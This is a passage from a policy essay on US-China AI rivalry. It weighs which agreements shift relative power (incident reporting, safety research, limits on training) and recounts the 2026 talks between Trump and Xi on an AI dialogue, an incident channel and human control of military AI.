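Such beliefs can go well beyond what the evidence supports. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American reaction to DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. After Sputnik, many Americans became convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time satellite photographs showed that the United States had been ahead, it was building hundreds of its own missiles. Officials had overestimated how much a rival stood to gain, as they also did with the domino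 theory in Indochina.

### Which agreements shift power

Rivals that can't agree to stop racing may still cooperate on things that hardly affect who wins. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), the United States has a security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think the two countries have plenty to discuss even if they aren't ready to slow down.

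Reporting incidents shifts power least. A government that warns its rival about an AI system spreading out of control gives away little that would help the rival build a better one. It might reveal a weakness in its own networks, but it can hold back the technical details until it has fixed the problem. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, without requiring either to reveal how its weapons worked.

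Safety research varies more in how much it strengthens a rival who receives it. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. These locks do not make a bomb more powerful, but many AI safety methods also make the product better. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It then helped turn language models into useful commercial assistants, so a method like this is a cumulative gain for whoever receives it.

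Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared several fields in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information, and found that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation. Verification research could also make later agreements possible.

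Limits on training shift power most, and the terms determine in whose favour. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, capability doubles every 3.6 months on both sides, and the follower does not depend on copying:

| Agreement | Lead in time afterwards | Lead in ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 3.8 |
| Both pause for six months | 7 months | 3.8 |
| Only the leader pauses for six months | 1 month | 1.2 |
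| Both halve their pace | 14 months | 3.8 |
| Neither may exceed the leader's present level | None after 7 months | 1.0 |

A ceiling at the leader's present level would appeal to China and alarm the United States, while an equal pause would preserve a gap that China wants to close. Naval powers faced the same problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. The ratio held for more than a decade, but Japan resented it and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

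A pause in training also leaves both sides free to build strength in other ways. If China spent the six months building chip factories, it would be less far behind when training resumed. If American companies spent them installing chips, the American lead would jump when the pause ended. An agreement that also covered chips would be harder to evade but would require much more inspection. Inspectors might also learn how the other side trains its models, which could give their own side a cumulative gain.

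### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed in Washington.

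During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). There was suspicion about relative gains from the start. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. She recommends keeping the talks separate from the economic contest.

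Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the new talks began in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI. Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that within hours both governments had published parallel statements about a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

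ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and expected the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government kept the word "AI" and expected it in November. Yet Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

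Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 nuclear agreement was more specific. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might make unanswered calls less likely.

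Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The record of the year's talks up to 5 December is uneven:

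| Subject | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | |
| AI under human control | China's account of what Xi told Trump, November | |
| Humans in military decisions | | Bessent, November |
| "Joint guardrails" | | Trump, November |
| Limits on training | | |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to ensure human control of AI, and that both sides agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". It does not mention military AI. Neither does the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued that day, although it promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the declaration in full.

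Bessent's wording leaves unclear which decisions the military agreement covers. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and later to major military operations. A rule about operations could let a commander approve an attack and leave software to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person chose the target.

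Every item the two governments wrote down shifts very little power, as one would expect of rivals who worry about cumulative gains. These items are also the easiest to promise, so the governments may equally have chosen them to have something to announce at summits. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), which makes limits on training unlikely for now.

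The competition over chips continued alongside the talks. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with that competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariff cuts and their trade truce.
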